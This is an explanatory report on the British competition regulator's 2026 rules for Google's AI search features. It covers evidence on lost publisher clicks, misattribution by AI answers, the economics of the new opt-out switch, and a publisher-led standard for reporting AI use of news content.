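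A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly show people one of three AI answers: a correct one that credits the BBC, a false one that credits the BBC, or the same false one with no source. They would then tell everyone which statements were false and ask how much they trusted the BBC. If trust was lower only among people who saw the false answer credited to the BBC, the error must have damaged the BBC's reputation. They could repeat the test with the answer shown as a phone alert under the BBC's logo, to see whether people blame the publisher more when they can't tell that AI wrote the text.

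## What regulators decided and what only the platforms can measure

Google can hide AI Overviews from randomly chosen users and count their clicks, which outside researchers cannot do. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) obtained the results of one such test before it imposed new rules on Google on 3 June 2026.

The CMA's powers come from a 2024 law on digital markets. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which means Google has substantial and entrenched market power there. The CMA notes that this status does not imply that Google has acted anti-competitively. The status allows the CMA to impose rules, provided they are effective and proportionate. The CMA therefore had to prove only that publishers had a problem that the rules would reduce at a reasonable cost, not how many visits they had lost.

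### The evidence on clicks

The CMA's *Consultation* (2026), published in January, describes a randomised experiment that Google ran internally. For searches that would trigger an AI Overview, Google compared clicks to publishers' sites with and without the summary. Clicks fell when the summary appeared, but the CMA removed the percentage from the public version as confidential. It also removed the figure for the fall across all searches, which it linked to AI Overviews appearing on only a minority of them.

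Agarwal and Sen's experiment had much the same design and found a 38% fall, but its participants were all Americans on desktop computers. Google's documents include a figure for Britain, but the CMA removed that too. SPUR's founders therefore have not seen the best existing estimate of what they lose per search, although the regulator has.

The CMA was confident about the direction of the effect. It wrote that Google's use of publishers' content in AI was having "a significant impact on traffic to publishers' websites".

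The CMA also collected data from 13 news and press publishers. Google Search supplied about 28% of their traffic and Google Discover another 9%, more than all other outside sources combined. The CMA cited such figures to show how important Google Search is to publishers. It said Google's market power in search leaves publishers no realistic option but to let Google crawl their sites.

Some of Google's data were more favourable to the company. The click-through rate on links inside AI Overviews more than doubled between August 2024 and June 2025, which the CMA attributed partly to changes in how Google displays those links. The CMA removed the rates for both dates, so the increase could be from a very low level.

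The CMA was much less certain about how far its rules would help. It estimated that they could be worth £6 million to £17 million a year to British web publishers, but this assumes that the rules protect 0.2% of publishers' digital revenue. The CMA calculated that this would mean recovering about 0.7% of publishers' visits from Google Search. In Agarwal and Sen's data, that would be roughly one in 25 of the clicks that AI Overviews remove.

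Using the same 0.2% assumption, the CMA estimated that people who read web content would gain £26 million to £94 million a year. It put Google's direct costs at no more than £40 million, so the lowest benefit estimate would not cover the highest cost. However, the CMA considered its benefit figures cautious and expected the real costs to be substantially lower. Google replied that the CMA had overstated the benefits, and disputed its figures for how much traffic Google sends to news publishers. In its final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA conceded that the benefits were hard to state precisely but still judged them "potentially very large".

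### The evidence on attribution and accuracy

The CMA had much less evidence when it considered whether AI Overviews misreport publishers. Publishers said they learned of false citations mainly from readers and their own staff. Iconic Media, a local news publisher, told the CMA that checking by hand was impossible at scale, and asked for alerts and a rapid correction process. The BBC submitted its own study, in which attribution strengthened readers' trust.

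Google said human raters review a sample of AI Overviews and that it receives hundreds of thousands of thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on its AI answers every day. The CMA accepted that Google had taken concrete steps to improve attribution and that its models had become materially more accurate in at least some settings. It also agreed with publishers that errors can seriously harm their reputations. But the CMA's final decision contains no estimate of how often AI Overviews are wrong.

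In January the CMA had expected Google to give publishers figures on accuracy. Google objected that this would reveal sensitive information to competitors and mainly help people trying to game its systems. The CMA dropped the idea. It reasoned that publishers would have nothing to compare Google's figures with, because its rivals publish none, and said it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services. The second reason is weak, because such evidence is hard to find when no company publishes its error rate. Google must still explain what it does to ensure and measure accuracy.

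The CMA also decided against a formal complaints procedure, because Google might have to handle complaints about a sizeable fraction of the billions of websites in its index. Publishers can instead withdraw the affected page from AI features. This may stop Google from misstating an article, but it doesn't correct what readers have already seen. Publishers also have no page to withdraw if an AI answer credits them with a report they never ran, as Meta AI did with Le Point.

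### What Google must do

The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) lists five duties. The table matches each one to the complaint it answers.

| Google must | Complaint it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Let publishers withhold content from its AI | Publishers could not refuse AI summaries without harming their ordinary search results | Payment to publishers that stay in |
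| Explain how its AI uses their content | Publishers don't know what happens to an article after Google crawls it | Commercial secrets |
| Give publishers figures on how people engage with their content in AI search features | Publishers can't tell how many readers these features send them | Visits that the summaries prevented |
| Take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately, and give readers a clear way to reach it | AI answers give missing, hidden or wrong credit | A procedure for correcting errors |
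| Explain its approach to attribution | Publishers can't see how Google decides whom to credit | Published error rates |

The right to withhold content is the most important change. Publishers could already keep their text out of AI Overviews with a setting called nosnippet, but it also removed the description under their ordinary search results. Google's research from 2019 found that showing less detail like this cut traffic to publishers by 45%. Under the new rules, Google may not lower a site's ranking or display its ordinary results differently because the site has opted out. Google also may not get round the opt-out by, for example, paying another company to crawl the site, but it can still use open-source datasets that contain the same articles.

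After the consultation, the CMA extended the right to cover fine-tuning. Google had argued that fine-tuning has nothing to do with lost traffic, and that excluding a site's articles might make Google's ranking systems worse at judging how relevant those articles are. The CMA was more concerned that Google could otherwise fine-tune its models on articles it was no longer allowed to use for grounding. Google does not have to remove material already in its models.

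The CMA did not adopt Guardian Media Group's proposal to split Google's crawler in two. It thought separate crawlers would be about as effective as the new controls but cost more. Google had put the cost at £150 million or more a year.

Most of the duties took effect on 3 December 2026, six months after the decision. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages. The rules protect publishers anywhere in the world, but only for AI answers shown to users in Britain.

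The CMA left SPUR's main grievance, the unpaid use of publishers' content, for later. It expects that the right to refuse will strengthen publishers in negotiations, and said it would bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value" if necessary. The rules apply only to Google, not to ChatGPT or Perplexity.

In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google's use of online content for AI breaches competition law. This is a harder case to make than the CMA's, because the Commission would have to show that Google broke the law. The CMA said in June that it would take account of any developments in the investigation.

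### What a publisher gains and loses by opting out

Google began testing the opt-out, a switch in Search Console, with some British sites on the day of the decision. According to InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, sites that use it don't appear in or get visits from AI Overviews, AI Mode or the AI summaries in Discover.

The switch keeps a publisher's pages out of the summary but doesn't remove the summary itself. If a newspaper opts out, Google can still use a rival's report or the government's announcement to tell readers that rail fares will rise by 4% in March. The newspaper then loses its link in the summary, which still appears above its ordinary search result.

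An example with invented numbers shows when opting out would pay. Suppose that a newspaper would get 100 visits from a group of searches if Google showed no AI Overviews. With them, its ordinary results bring 60 visits, in line with the loss of about 40% that Agarwal and Sen measured, and its links inside the summaries bring another 5. If the newspaper opts out and every summary remains, it gets 60 visits instead of 65. If every summary disappears, it gets 100. When the summaries disappear from a share *p* of the searches, it gets

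60 + 40*p* visits,

which is more than 65 only if *p* is above one in eight.

*p* is probably close to zero for a story that every newspaper has covered. It could be much higher for an exclusive investigation, at least until other sites write about it. If most publishers opted out together, Google would have fewer sources to use instead, but each publisher would take an immediate loss without knowing whether the others would follow.

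The calculation is less favourable for a site that gets many visits from links in AI answers. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports on a site that opted out to estimate how many of its clicks came from AI Overviews and AI Mode. A site that loses 21% of its clicks needs the rest to grow by 27% to make up for it. The site in the test may have gained some clicks on its ordinary results, if people who could no longer click its link in a summary clicked the one below. But this is a single site, and its traffic could have changed for other reasons during the test.

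At an industry conference in London on 30 June, publishers debated whether to try the switch. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out of Google*, reported that the audience heard it would be a "travesty" if no publishers used it. Eugene Huang of Prorata, an AI company that sponsored the discussion, called the CMA's ruling "pretty historic" but acknowledged that it did not give publishers everything they wanted.

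Google had also reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opt out. It was already paying two of SPUR's founders, the FT and the Guardian. If the condition applies to them, they would lose that income as well as links by opting out.

Google made its AI search opt-out available worldwide on 31 August, but few publishers seemed to have used it by November. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Chris Dicker, whose company owns the product-review site Trusted Reviews, as saying that "everyone is holding off" until they know how much traffic the AI features send them. *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026) pointed out in June that Google had released the opt-out without click data. The Economist had not tested it. Carly Steven of the Daily Mail said it still mattered for publishers to be where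 their readers are.

The switch is also all or nothing, so a publisher can't, for example, leave AI Overviews and stay in AI Mode. Many publishers had asked the CMA for separate controls, but the CMA thought these would make the choice too complicated. SPUR's founder, David Buttle, told Digiday, Abu-Fadel's source, that publishers may hesitate to use the switch because it also affects Discover. He thinks Google wants to send publishers just enough traffic that they choose to stay in its AI products.

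There appears to be no public count of the sites that have opted out. Google's compliance reports to the CMA, due every six months in the first year, must include data on the use of each control. The CMA expects Google to publish at least a summary.

Even an exact count of opt-outs will be hard to interpret. The CMA plans to treat both the use of the controls and new deals between Google and publishers as signs of whether its rules are working. But if the deals require publishers not to opt out, more deals will mean fewer opt-outs. A low count could mean that Google is paying publishers fairly or that they would lose too much by opting out. The CMA argued in January that the right to opt out would restrain Google even if publishers seldom used it, but the threat is weak if Google doesn't expect publishers to opt out.

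### The first click data from Google

On 1 December 2026, two days before the deadline, Google added clicks and click-through rates from AI Overviews and AI Mode to Search Console (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*). Until then, Search Console had shown publishers only how often their pages appeared in these features. Google also said it would add groups of related queries and a figure called AI impression share (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*).

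Google said that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI search features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, found that most of the websites he checked did not. Between the two periods he compared, every site appeared more often in AI search features, but the click-through rate fell for most. He warns that his sites are not a fair sample of the web.

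Neither finding shows how many clicks publishers have lost. Search Console can count the people who saw a link in a summary and clicked it, but not those who would have clicked an ordinary result if there had been no summary. A publisher with 1,000 clicks from AI features might have had 3,000 clicks without those features, or 800. Wilson-Beales makes the same point about displaced traffic.

The new rules should make it easier to check Google's claim that AI Overviews send higher-quality clicks. The CMA expects Google to label visits that come from AI features, so that publishers can see in their own data whether those readers stay longer or subscribe more often. Google had argued that publishers already had the tools to judge this. The CMA disagreed. It preferred labels to a quality score from Google because publishers would trust their own measurements more.

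Publishers could learn more once they can withhold single pages, starting in March 2027. A newspaper could pick half of its evergreen articles at random, opt them out, and compare their search visits with those of the other half. Choosing at random would remove the selection effect that makes most publishers' own figures unreliable. But the test would measure the effect of opting out, not of AI Overviews, because Google could still show summaries based on other sites.

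### SPUR's Content Telemetry Standard

Google's new figures cover only its AI search features. The CMA did not require similar data for the Gemini assistant, where it expects competition to encourage Google to provide it. It has no such rules for other companies' assistants. SPUR's Content Telemetry Standard, published in October 2026, is meant to get comparable data from any AI company through automatic reports from the company's systems to the publisher.

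Press Gazette's *SPUR publishes common language for tracking AI use of publisher content* describes the five events in the June draft. The table also shows how much of each event a publisher can already see.

| Event | What happens | What a publisher can see without the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | An AI system fetches the article | Visits by AI crawlers to its own site |
| Grounding | The system loads the article into the material for an answer | Nothing |
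| Citation | The answer explicitly refers to the article | Only what it finds by asking test questions |
| Display | A user sees the reference or content from the article | Appearances in Google's AI search features |
| Engagement | The user clicks, copies, shares or tells an AI agent to act | Clicks that arrive with a recognisable source |

Grounding is the biggest gap, since crawler visits are a poor measure of how many answers use an article. Citations miss part of this use too. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that Perplexity's Sonar model visited about ten relevant pages per query but cited only three or four. OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed to cite almost all the relevant sites it visited, but the researchers thought this was most likely because only some of its searches were disclosed. Under SPUR's standard, a publisher could compare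 grounding with citations to see how often an AI company used the publisher's work without credit.

These figures are mainly meant for setting prices. According to News Machines, a newsletter about AI and the media, publishers signed all their existing AI deals without such data. Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* also describes the aim as a licensing system based on use. If AI systems draw on an article for 10,000 answers a month and cite it in 500 of them, a publisher that charges per citation would be paid for a twentieth of the uses.

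To comply, an AI company must report each event separately and in real time, to an address the publisher chooses. SPUR designed these terms so that a publisher can make reporting a condition of a licence, for example through Really Simple Licensing. A company that copies articles without a licence would not have to report anything.

No AI company appears to have announced adopting the standard. Companies that already pay publishers might accept it to get access to more content, but detailed reports would also show publishers how much more they could charge.

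Even with full adoption, the standard would leave large gaps in the evidence on both complaints. It would count the clicks an AI answer produced but not the visits it prevented. Measuring those still requires comparing people who see AI answers with people who don't. None of the five events records whether the answer was correct, so an AI company could accurately report a citation of the BBC even if the sentence beside it was false.

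Publishers would also have to trust most of the reports. As News Machines points out, they can check retrieval against their own records, but only the AI company observes the other four events, and it may have to pay for the events it reports. OpenAttribution, which also proposes a common reporting format, similarly notes that publishers' server logs show what AI systems fetched and the rest is in the AI companies' logs. Google's figures in Search Console are self-reported too, but the CMA can demand the underlying data and appoint outside experts to examine them. SPUR has no such powers, so its members would have to negotiate a right to audit in each licence.
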